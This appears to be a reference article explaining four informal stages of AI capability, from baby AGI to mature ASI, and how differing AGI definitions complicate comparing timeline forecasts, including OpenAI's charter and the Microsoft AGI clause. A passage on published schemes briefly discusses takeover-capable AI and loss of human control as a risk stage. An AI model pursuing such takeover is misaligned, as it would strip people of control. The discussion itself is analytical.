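# Stages of AI capability from early AGI to mature superintelligence, and their use in comparing timeline forecasts

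## What an AI timeline forecast predicts

An AI timeline forecast predicts when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability. The level people name most often is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive work. The level beyond it is superintelligence (ASI), loosely AI that greatly exceeds people in nearly all of that work. Researchers, executives and forecasting groups publish dates for both. Their dates for AGI range from "already here" to a decade or more away, partly because they disagree about how fast AI is improving and partly because they mean different things by "AGI".

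At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said AGI was five to ten years away. In March, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company NVIDIA, said it had already arrived. Huang was responding to the podcaster Lex Fridman, who had defined AGI as an AI that can start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, Huang's answer depends on the fact that this definition didn't require the company to last. An AI agent that wrote a small web app, sold it to a few billion people for 50 cents each and then went out of business would meet it. A moment later, Huang put the chance of 100,000 such agents building NVIDIA at zero.

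Hassabis had a much harder test in mind. In his Davos answer, reproduced in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), he defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities people have, "and I mean all". Such a system could come up with a theory like general relativity or a new genre of art, and control a body as well as elite athletes do. Huang's claim doesn't imply that today's AI can do this, and Hassabis's definition doesn't rule out an AI agent making a short-lived hit app, so both men could be right even though their dates are at least five years apart.

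### A milestone and a probability distribution

A complete forecast needs a milestone, which is a stated condition whose date the forecaster predicts, and a probability distribution over dates. The forecaster assigns a probability to each year and leaves some for "much later" and "never".

Most people who quote a forecast reduce the distribution to one number, usually the median, which is the date by which the forecaster sees a 50% chance that AI has reached the milestone. The median is easy to confuse with the mode, the most likely year. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving in 2027, 14% in 2028, 11% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, and spreads the other 50% thinly over the following decades. The mode is 2027, but the median is the end of 2030, when the cumulative chance reaches 50%. Both are fair summaries of the same forecast. The median of an AI forecast is often later than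 the mode, because a milestone can arrive only a few years earlier than expected but can arrive decades later.

Newspapers confused modal and median forecasts in their coverage of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. At the time, the AGI median of one author, Daniel Kokotajlo, was 2028, and that of another, Eli Lifland, was 2031, though many readers took the title as a confident prediction. When the group released a new model, The Guardian and others compared the old modal year with a model output that used median inputs, and reported a delay. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) compares the medians instead. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's had moved to December 2030 and Lifland's to January 2035. Their forecasts had therefore lengthened by very roughly two and a half and three and a half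 years, but from later starting points than the headlines implied.

A forecast of just "AGI in 2030" therefore leaves unclear how uncertain the speaker is and which milestone they mean. If 2030 is a median, the speaker gives even odds to a later date but hasn't said how much later it might be. One person with that median might be astonished if AGI hadn't arrived by 2035, while another might consider it quite ordinary. The milestone matters at least as much. In a mid-2026 snapshot from the forecasting platform Metaculus, the median date for the first "weakly general" AI system is 3 September 2027, with a range from September 2026 to November 2029. The date for the first "general" AI system is 8 November 2030, which is more than three years later and falls after the entire range for the weaker milestone.

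The same problem arises when following one forecaster over time. By late spring 2026 Hassabis was telling a Stanford audience that AGI would come around 2030, "plus or minus a year". Later that year his estimate was two to three years, which *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026) gives as 2028 or 2029. The article attributes part of the change to progress in AI agents, systems that carry out multistep tasks with tools, and adds that Hassabis had meant some of his urgent language to make governments and the public pay attention. His definition of AGI may also have become less demanding. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, whereas at Davos he had required every ability and a body as well. The reporter may simply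 have shortened his definition, and the dates alone don't show whether it changed. Marcus, who shares the Davos definition, sides with the slower January estimate and expects no AGI this decade.

### Why one finish line used to be enough

Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in a 1997 paper for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and can be used wherever an operation would otherwise need human intelligence (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*). A few years later, Shane Legg, who went on to co-found DeepMind, independently suggested the same term to Ben Goertzel. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he wanted a better title than "Real AI" for a book he was editing with Cassio Pennachin. The book's definition covered systems with some self-understanding and self-control that solve varied problems and learn to solve new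 ones. Unlike Gubrud's, it did not compare systems with humans, so the two earliest definitions already set different thresholds for AGI.

For a long time, the vagueness of the term "AGI" did little harm. Researchers wanted a word to separate their ambition from narrow AI, meaning programs that each do one thing, such as filtering spam or recognising zip codes. Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, argued in 2026 that AGI is a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. Such a vague term was good enough when AI was far from all of them, but she claims that AI systems now meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'. If AI had progressed smoothly from mouse to chimp to human level, it would have met all the definitions at about the same time, and nobody would have had to choose between them.

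Definitions of AGI differ partly because generality and level of intelligence are separate dimensions. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser (2026) contrasts a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but which people could ask to do almost anything. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, cares about generality and so holds that AGI arrived with language models. Goertzel, after trying OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, found that it did only things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. OpenAI's own definition uses another criterion, economically valuable work. After Astra's release in September 2026, Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, both said AGI was here, but the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither specified a definition.

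Toner would stop using the term "AGI" and have people name the specific change they expect to matter, such as AI that fully automates AI research, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. She objects less to "superintelligence", which is just as vague but still far enough away to be useful as a rough reference point. A less drastic option is to keep the familiar terms and divide the progression into four stages, from baby AGI to mature ASI.

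### Jagged capability

AI capability has not climbed smoothly because it is jagged, with AI far above human level at some tasks and below it at others at the same time. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) explains that the term describes the uneven boundary between what AI can and cannot do. For example, Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 described a leading model that solved graduate-level physics questions but read analogue clocks correctly only about half the time, according to Exame's *IA resolve questões de nível PhD, mas erra ao ler um relógio* (2026). Since that report came out in April, the gaps in the strongest models have become harder to summarise briefly.

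In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a November 2026 post in the newsletter One Useful Thing, the entrepreneurship professor Ethan Mollick describes a test of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2, to which he had early access. He asked it to find an open question in entrepreneurship research and write the paper. The model chose the question, found public data and estimated that new company registrations rose about 17 percent when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about the same share when the UK raised its fee from £12 to £50. On a first read, Mollick thought the paper was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students, but he judged it unpublishable. It ran to 182 pages because the model had answered every criticism with a new analysis and cut nothing. The model had also not properly preregistered the study (publicly fixed its methods in advance), although he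 had told it to. A person who could choose the question and do the analysis would very rarely make these mistakes.

OpenAI's strongest public model has a similar profile. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. Both writers report impressions rather than measurements, though they agree that the models are now weaker in judgement than in knowledge or skill.

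Mollick's most useful test for comparing forecasts was whether a model could run a business, though he stopped it halfway. He told the model to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas and chose a service telling equipment sales representatives which parks and water projects local governments were planning. It then read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. The model estimated its chance of success at 20 to 40 percent. Mollick thought that a few hours of human work a week would make it a real attempt, and concluded that if AGI means an AI consistently running a business independently, it has probably not arrived. Eight months earlier, with a weaker model, Huang had said yes to what sounds like the same test. Their answers differ mostly because Mollick requires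 the AI to run the business consistently.

Burnell and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, propose a way to measure jaggedness. They would test an AI system on ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, recording the share of people it outperforms on each. The comparison group would be a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A system that beat 95 percent of those adults on nine faculties and 30 percent on the tenth would plausibly count as AGI under a definition that covers "most" cognitive tasks, but not under one that requires all of them. If the tenth faculty improved slowly, two people using these definitions could date AGI many years apart while agreeing about every test result.

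### Takeoff, use and physical work

A timeline is a forecast of when AI reaches a milestone. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and its speed is a separate question. Two forecasters can both expect AGI in 2030 while one expects superintelligence a year later and the other thirty years later, and they should prepare for the following decade very differently. Lifland's January 2026 forecasts illustrate the distinction. He expected the automation of coding about a year and a half later than his group's model predicted, but AGI a year and a half earlier, because he thought the model's takeoff was too slow. The AI Futures Project considers takeoff at least as important to forecast as timelines and says it gets far less attention.

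Capability also differs from use. Huang's favourite example is radiology. He told Fridman that AI could read scans at a superhuman level by about 2020. Researchers had predicted that radiologists would disappear, but he said that their number grew and there is now a shortage. His explanation is that faster reading lets hospitals treat more patients. The example illustrates the difference slightly less well than he suggests, because reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, and an AI that does that part was never capable of the whole job. Still, a forecaster predicting when AI would become superhuman at reading scans would have needed a very different year from one predicting when it would replace radiologists.

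*AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay from AI Snake Oil, goes further and argues that even if AI passed an agreed threshold of capability, nothing would follow from that event for businesses, policymakers or safety. This seems mostly right for the wider economy, at least in the short run. The argument is weaker for AI that automates AI research, because the company that builds such a system can use it at once, without waiting for hospitals or law firms to reorganise.

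Definitions of AGI also differ in whether they include physical work. At Davos, Hassabis counted bodily skill as part of AGI and said robotics was still "way off". But Google DeepMind, which he runs, has described AGI as AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks, according to a list of definitions that Toner collected. Mollick's definition is narrower still. It requires AI to be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer. He points out that this leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. Adding physical work to a milestone can never make its date earlier, and makes it later by however long robots lag behind software.

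## The four stages from baby AGI to mature ASI

Baby AGI is the first AI that can do much of human cognitive work, though it has clear gaps and needs people to fill them. Mature AGI matches skilled people in practically all cognitive work, reliably and without human help. Baby ASI beats the best individual experts in nearly every field but is not far more capable than humanity as a whole. Mature ASI is far more capable than all of humanity combined.

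These labels are informal, and no standard text defines all four as a set. The working definitions here draw on published schemes that make similar distinctions. The closest published vocabulary is in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025), whose scale runs from "Baby AGI" to "Full AGI" and then to superintelligence, which it does not divide in two. Its Baby AGI must also do more than the working definition requires, including improving itself in several domains, keeping track of a project for at least 30 days, and finding and installing at least one new family of software tools on its own.

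### A drug programme at each stage

Drug discovery is a useful example because it mixes many kinds of work. A company picks a biological target, such as a protein that drives a disease, and finds a molecule that acts on it. It then tests the molecule in cells and animals, runs trials in patients and asks a regulator for approval. The four stages concern only the cognitive work, so at every stage people or robots still have to handle the samples and patients have to take the drug.

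A baby AGI could do much of the thinking in a drug programme. It could read the research on a disease, suggest targets, design molecules, draft a trial protocol and analyse the results. Scientists would still have to catch its mistakes, keep the programme on track for months and decide when to abandon a molecule. Some of the mistakes might be odd, like Claude Fable 5.2's failure to preregister Mollick's study properly, which in a drug trial could make the results useless to a regulator. A sign of baby AGI would be that a much smaller team could run the same programme with the AI's help, but the programme would stall if the team left. The strongest models of late 2026 plausibly belong at this stage, although the phrase "much of human cognitive work" is too vague to settle the question.

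A mature AGI could do all the cognitive work in a drug development programme. It would choose the target, order experiments from contract laboratories, monitor the safety data, stop a trial that was going badly and write the application to the regulator. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, describes a similar system in a research hospital. It would keep up with every new medical paper, design treatment plans and manage clinical trials at the level of the hospital's top specialists, and could do this for several hospitals at once. People would still supply the goal, the physical work and any legally required signatures. One approved drug would be weak evidence of mature AGI, because a programme can get lucky. A string of programmes that succeeded about as often as a good company's, without staff having to rescue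 them, would be much stronger evidence, especially if the same system had a similar record in unrelated fields such as law and engineering.

A baby ASI would be better at chemistry, immunology and statistics than the best human specialist in each field. It might find a drug target that every specialist had overlooked because seeing it takes expert knowledge of all three. Experts could probably follow its reasoning afterwards, but they couldn't have produced it. In the post *Four Phases of AGI*, a comparable stage begins when people regularly find that they know of no human who could have done what the AI just did. Blind comparisons with leading specialists would make this loose test more rigorous. Together, the world's drug companies, universities and hospitals would still know and do more than the AI, which would depend on them for data, experiments and much of the basic research.

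A mature ASI would outperform all of those institutions combined. It might understand the body well enough to design a treatment for each patient, or replace drugs with a technology that nobody has thought of. But *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) stresses that superintelligence would not be omnipotent, and that nobody can be certain it would cure ageing. The paper adds that people would still have to direct it towards results they find worthwhile. Researchers could not confirm this stage by direct competition, because they can't assemble all of humanity to compete against the system. They would have to infer it from results, such as more medical progress in one year than the whole world had made in the previous fifty.

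### Where published schemes draw the lines

The border between baby and mature ASI follows a distinction in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. This most naturally means that it outperforms the best individual, though not necessarily everyone working together. He reserves "strong superintelligence" for a level vastly greater than present-day humanity's combined intellect.

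Bostrom also has a milestone, "crossover", with no counterpart among the four stages. It is the point beyond which the AI itself does most of the work of improving it. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, describes his curve of machine intelligence, which passes the human level, then crossover, then the level of human civilisation, and finally strong superintelligence. The guide uses Google to show how far from crossover a useful tool can be. If Google's staff spend half a percent of their working time on searches, a search engine that is 10 percent faster saves them only 0.05 percent of their working time, so one improvement barely speeds up the next.

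Aguirre's table in Keep the Future Human sets an unusually high bar for AGI. "Full" AGI performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, which no person can do. Aguirre compares it to a large group of top experts combined. A forecast for full AGI is therefore closer to a forecast for baby ASI than to one for mature AGI. The level below full AGI, "expert-competitive" AI, does most tasks at expert level but has limited autonomy and still makes occasional dumb mistakes.

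Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind differ from Aguirre in the other direction. They define AGI as matching a median person at most cognitive tasks, and ASI as outperforming large groups of experts. They say a system that matches but does not exceed experts across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their AGI and ASI. Under the working definitions, that system is a mature AGI.

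The phases in *Four Phases of AGI* are below-human, human-level, moderately superhuman and superintelligent. They closely resemble the four stages but start lower. The below-human phase covers chatbots of the GPT-4 era. The human-level phase requires AI to do a wide range of valuable tasks but not necessarily all of them, so it includes both baby AGI and mature AGI. The superintelligent phase begins when AI is powerful enough that it would reliably win a struggle against humanity.

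The term "overwhelming superintelligence" also combines intelligence with power. Some people who worry about an AI takeover use it for AI that is overwhelmingly smarter than all of humanity, because others now use "superintelligence" for systems that are only very good at some tasks. Critics object that AI need not be smarter than humanity to overwhelm it, since the outcome also depends on people's defences and how much of their strength they muster. One proposed replacement is "takeover-capable AI", which describes the danger without implying a particular level of intelligence. Critics also want to distinguish AI that nobody can control from AI that could quickly build such a system, because the two call for different precautions. Supporters of the term accept that AI can be overwhelming in several ways and count stronger defences as one of the remedies. The critics' first objection seems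 right for forecasting, because a date for "overwhelming" AI could move if governments improved their computer security, even if AI progressed exactly as expected. The working definition of mature ASI avoids this problem by comparing only abilities.

Two other schemes also show that a stage's name is an unreliable guide to its capabilities. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* describes AI that modestly exceeds people at almost all economically meaningful tasks, which is very close to baby ASI. The main criterion for "Superhuman AGI" in *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) is that AI can fully replace people in real-world tasks. A mature AGI could do that in cognitive work, although the name suggests a stage like baby ASI.

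| Scheme | Nearest to baby AGI | Nearest to mature AGI | Nearest to baby ASI | Nearest to mature ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | No separate level | Human baseline: a representative adult with modern tools (somewhat lower) | Superintelligence: greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains | Strong superintelligence: vastly exceeds humanity combined |
| Keep the Future Human | Expert-competitive AI: most tasks at expert level, limited autonomy | No separate level | Full AGI: essentially all tasks at or above top expert level | Superintelligence: outperforms collective human expertise |
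| *Four Phases of AGI* | Human-level AGI: a wide range of valuable tasks | Human-level AGI, upper end | Moderately superhuman AGI: feats beyond any known person | Superintelligent AGI: would win a struggle against humanity |
| Chojecki | Baby AGI: improves itself in several domains | Full AGI: equals professionals in all families of tasks | Superintelligence: better than people at any task | No separate level |
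| Second Thoughts | No separate level | No separate level | Intermediate superintelligence: modestly exceeds people at almost all economic tasks | No separate level |
| *How Far Are We From AGI* | Embryonic AGI: equals people on specific benchmarks (somewhat lower) | Superhuman AGI: can fully replace people in real-world tasks | No separate level | Ultimate AGI: far beyond human capacity, develops without people |
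| "Overwhelming superintelligence" | No separate level | No separate level | "Moderate" superintelligence | Overwhelmingly smarter than all of humanity |

### Why the borders blur

Suppose an AI designs molecules better than any chemist but can't tell when a trial is no longer worth running. It is at the level of a baby ASI on the first task and a baby AGI on the second. Anyone who wants to assign it a single stage has to decide how much weight to give the weakness.

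A single weak ability counts heavily on Chojecki's scale. The scale scores a system from 0 to 1 on ten abilities, such as planning and memory, and combines the scores in a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root. A zero on any ability makes the total zero. With the default weights, a system that scores 0.95 on everything except memory, where it scores 0.1, gets a total of about 0.76, compared with about 0.87 from an ordinary weighted average. It also fails the separate minimum for memory, which is 0.7 for Baby AGI and 0.5 for the level below that. A drug programme would soon fail if the AI running it forgot last month's results, and an ordinary average would mostly hide that weakness, so the penalty is useful even though it seems harsh on a system with nine abilities close to those of an expert team.

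*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends, much as Toner does, that policymakers watch for specific dangerous abilities instead of AGI. Its two examples are expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. This makes sense for policy because one dangerous ability can matter by itself. It is less useful for comparing forecasts because many forecasters give dates only for general levels of capability.

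Jaggedness could also make mature AGI a very short stage. Genewein and colleagues expect the first human-level AGI to already be superhuman at many tasks. If its developers fixed its last serious weakness, it might go almost directly from baby AGI to baby ASI, so that nobody would use a system that only matched skilled people at everything.

Copying makes the border between mature AGI and baby ASI less clear. A company with one mature AGI could run as many copies as its chips allowed, each starting with everything the original had learned. A million copies working on drug discovery would be a very large research field, and Genewein and colleagues count a collective of millions of instances as a single ASI if it performs well enough. Whether the copies amounted to a baby ASI would depend on the problem. They could examine a million molecules at once, but they might all fail at a problem that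 needs one unusually deep insight.

Chojecki proposes a way to measure what teamwork adds. An evaluator gives a single agent and a team the same total budget, then calculates how much the team closes the gap between the single agent's score and a perfect score. If the agent scores 0.6 out of 1 and the team scores 0.8, the team has closed half the gap. The evaluator then lowers this figure if the agents got stuck or spent their time on useless messages. The measure shows whether AIs cooperate well, but because the budget is fixed, it can't show what a million copies with a million times the budget would achieve.

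Copying also affects how long baby ASI might last. *Four Phases of AGI* reproduces a 1999 chart by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted that computers would match one human brain in 2023 and all human brains in 2050. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the software, is growing about tenfold a year. Ten more years of that growth would multiply effective compute by ten billion, more than the number of people alive. If raw computing power were all that mattered, going from one human brain to all of them would then take about ten years, rather than the 27 Kurzweil predicted.

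Cost and speed change what a given level of skill can achieve. A mature AGI that could run a drug programme but needed $1 billion of computing to do it would meet the definition, yet hardly anyone would use it. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, the computing would cost about $250,000 after six years and less than $1,000 after ten, even if the AI became no more skilled. An AI that thought 100 times faster than people could design molecules and analyse results much sooner, but it couldn't make cells grow or patients recover any faster.

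The human baseline also rises as people's tools improve. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it for the answer, so no AI would ever count as superhuman. Genewein and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing ASI with experts who have only the technology of 2010.

### Why the stages are still useful

Some of the largest expected effects of AI may come at different stages. *Four Phases of AGI* associates job loss and concentrated wealth with human-level AI, loss of human control with moderately superhuman AI, and technologies that people can't yet imagine with superintelligence. In the drug example, a company might cut its research staff at the baby AGI stage, decades before anyone saw medicine that today's scientists can't imagine. The match between effects and stages is rough. *Four Phases of AGI* also notes that human-level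 systems could automate AI development, which might bring on the later dangers quickly.

What people worry about also depends a good deal on the stage at which they expect progress to stop. Someone who thinks AI will level off near human ability may see unemployment as the worst case, while someone who expects it to surpass humanity as a whole will care more about alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* observes that even relative sceptics of existential risk now often expect AGI within ten years or think it has arrived, and suggests that their disagreement with more worried people is probably still mostly about timelines. If so, the two sides must disagree about when AI will reach some stage beyond what they call AGI.

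The policies people support can also depend on which stage they expect. According to *The Three AI Pills* (2026), expecting AGI was enough to justify most measures under serious consideration in August 2026, such as more safety testing and better enforcement of export controls. Measures with real downsides appeal mainly to people who also expect superintelligence soon. A government would therefore need an ASI forecast to weigh those measures, but could adopt the others without one.

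Separate dates for each stage also show how fast a takeoff each forecaster expects. *Four Phases of AGI* gives one possible scenario in which human-level AI begins in 2025, moderately superhuman AI in 2028 and superintelligence in 2035. A commenter on the piece expected human-level AI at about the same time, between 2025 and 2027, but expected moderately superhuman AI four months to a year later and superintelligence one to eight months after that. Getting from human-level AI to superintelligence therefore takes ten years in the scenario and five to twenty months in the commenter's forecast.

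Bostrom's model of takeoff helps explain such a disagreement. In the model, the rate at which intelligence improves equals the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of further improvement. A forecaster who thinks AI will soon supply most of the effort will expect short gaps between stages, while one who expects shortages of data, chips or electricity will expect longer ones. Bostrom thought the passage to superintelligence would probably take anywhere from minutes to years. *Superintelligence 6* expresses doubt about this, and the discussion under the guide includes the objection that growing interest in a project doesn't show that the project will come to rival the rest of the world as a source of its own improvement. *Foom & Doom 1* describes extreme scenarios in which AI goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, and so may skip the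 middle stages.

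## OpenAI's definition of AGI as economically valuable work

The four stages compare AI with people by ability, while OpenAI compares them by the paid work they can do. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and states that the company's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. For almost seven years, a partnership worth billions of dollars depended partly on this definition.

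OpenAI has also defined AGI more loosely, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which appears in the list of definitions Toner collected. An AI that could solve almost any puzzle but lost track of every project after a day might meet this definition but not the charter's. The charter's definition is more precise, but nearly every phrase in it has more than one reasonable reading.

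### What each phrase leaves open

"Highly autonomous" excludes AI that needs people to correct or finish its work. An AI that drafts contracts for a lawyer to fix isn't doing the lawyer's job autonomously, even if the drafts are good. Human employees have managers too, so a sensible reading is that the AI needs no more supervision than a competent employee in the same job.

The definition uses the plural "systems", so a tax program, a program that reads medical scans and a fleet of self-driving lorries might count towards it together, even if each could do only one job. Enough such programs could do most of the economy's work without any of them being general, though most people would hesitate to call the collection a general intelligence.

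The phrase "outperform humans" does not specify which humans. An AI that prepares tax returns better than 60 percent of accountants outperforms the typical accountant but not the best. Employers would usually compare it with the person they would otherwise hire, who is rarely the best in the field. The phrase also omits cost. An AI that needed $500 of computing to do an hour of a $50-an-hour accountant's work slightly better would outperform the accountant on quality but get no customers. An AI that did the work slightly worse for $1 might take most of the market.

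Whether AI counts as AGI can depend on whether "most" refers to jobs, hours, wages or tasks. Imagine an economy of 100 people who all work the same hours. Forty have office jobs that pay $100,000 a year and sixty have manual jobs that pay $50,000. If AI can do all the office work and none of the manual work, it can do 40 percent of the work by jobs or hours, but 57 percent by wages ($4 million out of $7 million). It is therefore AGI if "most" refers to wages, but not if it refers to jobs or hours. Counting tasks can give a different answer again, because AI may be able to do most of the tasks in a job but not the whole job, as with Huang's radiologists. If AI can do only 90 percent of the tasks in every job, it can do most tasks but no complete job.

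Read literally, "economically valuable work" includes physical work such as nursing, cooking and laying bricks, as well as cognitive work. If "most" referred to jobs, software without capable robots could therefore never meet the definition in the 100-person economy. It's also unclear whether the phrase covers unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children, which is valuable but has no price.

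The definition also leaves open which year's work counts. In 1800 most people worked on the land, and machines now plough, thresh and spin far better than people can. By the standards of 1800, machines have long outperformed humans at most economically valuable work, although they would fail on autonomy because people usually operate them. People moved into new kinds of work that machines couldn't do, many of which nobody in 1800 could have described.

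Something similar could happen with AI. If the definition refers to the work of 2018, the threshold is fixed and AI can eventually reach it. If it refers to whatever work people are paid for at the time, the threshold moves, because people will tend to shift to work that AI does badly. AI would then reach it only by learning new kinds of work about as fast as people do. Reaching this moving threshold would be much more drastic, since workers who lost their jobs would have few new ones to move to. Toner considers AI as adaptable as people a milestone in its own right, because it could cause massive, permanent job loss.

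### The price problem

Measuring AI by the value of its work is also difficult because AI can change what the work is worth. Suppose an economy consists of ten tasks, each worth $10, and AI learns to do six of them. At the old prices, AI does $60 of the $100 of work, or 60 percent, which counts as "most".

Now suppose AI does those six tasks so cheaply that competition pushes their price down to $0.10 each. If people still buy each task once, the six are worth $0.60 together, the four that people still do are worth $40, and the total is $40.60. AI's measured share has fallen from 60 percent to about 1.5 percent because its work became cheaper, even though it does the same work as before. The economy also appears to have shrunk by more than half, although everybody still gets the same ten things.

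In practice, people buy more of what becomes cheaper, so quantities wouldn't stay fixed. But for AI's share to return to half, people would have to spend as much on its six tasks as the $40 they spend on the other four. At $0.10 each, that means buying 400 tasks instead of six, or about 67 times as many of each. That might happen with translation or computer code, but not with tax returns, because people don't need many more of them when the price falls.

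One solution is to keep using the old prices, which gives 60 percent. This works well for a few years, but the answer increasingly describes an economy that no longer exists. Another is to value each task at what a person would charge to do it today. This seems closer to what the definition is about, although accountants' wages may also fall once AI can do accounts. Neither method is wrong, but a forecaster who doesn't choose one could forecast AI's abilities well and still appear to be wrong. A question about AI's share of current spending might never resolve "yes", even if AI did most of what people were paid for in 2018.

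Toner prefers physical indicators such as energy use to economic statistics, because some of the people who have thought hardest about advanced AI apparently expect that it could transform the world without producing extraordinary economic figures. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who proposes her own milestones, inspired the idea of using physical indicators.

### Which stage each reading picks out

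The charter's definition can refer to quite different stages, depending on how one reads it.

| Reading of the definition | Nearest stage |
|---|---|
| Most of today's computer-based tasks, one at a time, with people setting them up and checking the results | Baby AGI |
| Most cognitive work by wages, without unusual supervision, at the level of a typical worker | Between baby AGI and mature AGI |
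| Most complete cognitive jobs, including new kinds of work as they appear | Mature AGI |
| Most work of every kind, including physical work | Mature AGI, plus capable robots |
| Most cognitive work, done better than the best individual worker in each field | Close to baby ASI |

The first reading interprets "highly autonomous" very loosely, though people who say AGI is already here may mean something like it. The second is probably the most natural, except that it leaves out physical work. It falls short of mature AGI because "most" is less than "practically all". An AI could do 60 percent of cognitive work, measured by wages, entirely on its own and be very bad at the other 40 percent.

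None of the readings identifies mature ASI, because the definition compares AI with human workers, and both a baby ASI and a mature ASI would easily outperform them. A forecast that uses the charter's definition therefore gives a date for some kind of AGI, and the forecaster has to give a separate date for superintelligence.

### What the definition meant for Microsoft

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. In return, OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, so someone would eventually have to decide when AGI had arrived. According to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI.

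The 36-page contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract's definition is nearly identical to the charter's, except that it refers to "a highly autonomous system" in the singular. The collection of tax, radiology and driving programs that might meet the charter's definition would therefore probably fail the contract's. Under the clause, OpenAI could gain from declaring AGI early and Microsoft from disputing it, and the wording left plenty of room for both to argue their case.

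A 2023 agreement reportedly added a financial test. The Information reported in December 2024 that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder describes this as an addition to the work-based definition, so OpenAI would have had to meet both. At the time, the company was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

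Profit is easier to count than "most economically valuable work", but it doesn't measure how much of that work AI can do. In the ten-task example, a company whose AI did six tasks perfectly would make almost nothing if rivals sold the same six at cost. A company with a popular product and few competitors could earn $100 billion from AI that was far from AGI, as dominant search engines have shown. The profit test therefore doesn't correspond to any of the four stages. It also still required judgement, because OpenAI's systems only had to be able to generate the profits, and somebody would have had to decide whether they could.

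In October 2025 the companies changed the process again, so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft would also lose less from such a declaration, because its rights to OpenAI's models and products would now last through 2032 and include models that came after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. Verification would also end OpenAI's revenue-sharing arrangement with Microsoft and the exclusive right of Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, to offer access to OpenAI's models through an API, the interface that other companies' software uses. The announcement gave no criteria for the panel to apply. In February 2026 the two companies said in a joint statement that the definition and the process were unchanged.

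On 27 April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft published matching statements of new terms that made AGI irrelevant to OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. These terms were still in force in late 2026. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI still pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, and both OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) describe these payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft no longer shares its revenue with OpenAI. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) reports that the companies scrapped the AGI clause, and quotes a person familiar with Microsoft's position who said it had given up exclusivity in return for certainty.

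OpenAI and Microsoft first added a profit figure to the definition, then a panel, and finally replaced it with calendar dates. This is partial evidence that the definition failed, but Microsoft might have wanted to remove even a precise clause, because it still wouldn't have known when its rights would end. The history is more useful for interpreting forecasts of when OpenAI will declare AGI. Until April 2026, such forecasts were partly about a negotiation in which a declaration could cost Microsoft a lot of money. Since then, a declaration has had much less effect on either company's finances. When Brockman announced the "AGI era" in September, he pointed out that the term no longer had a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", as Siegler recounts in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

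### GDPval, an attempt to measure the work

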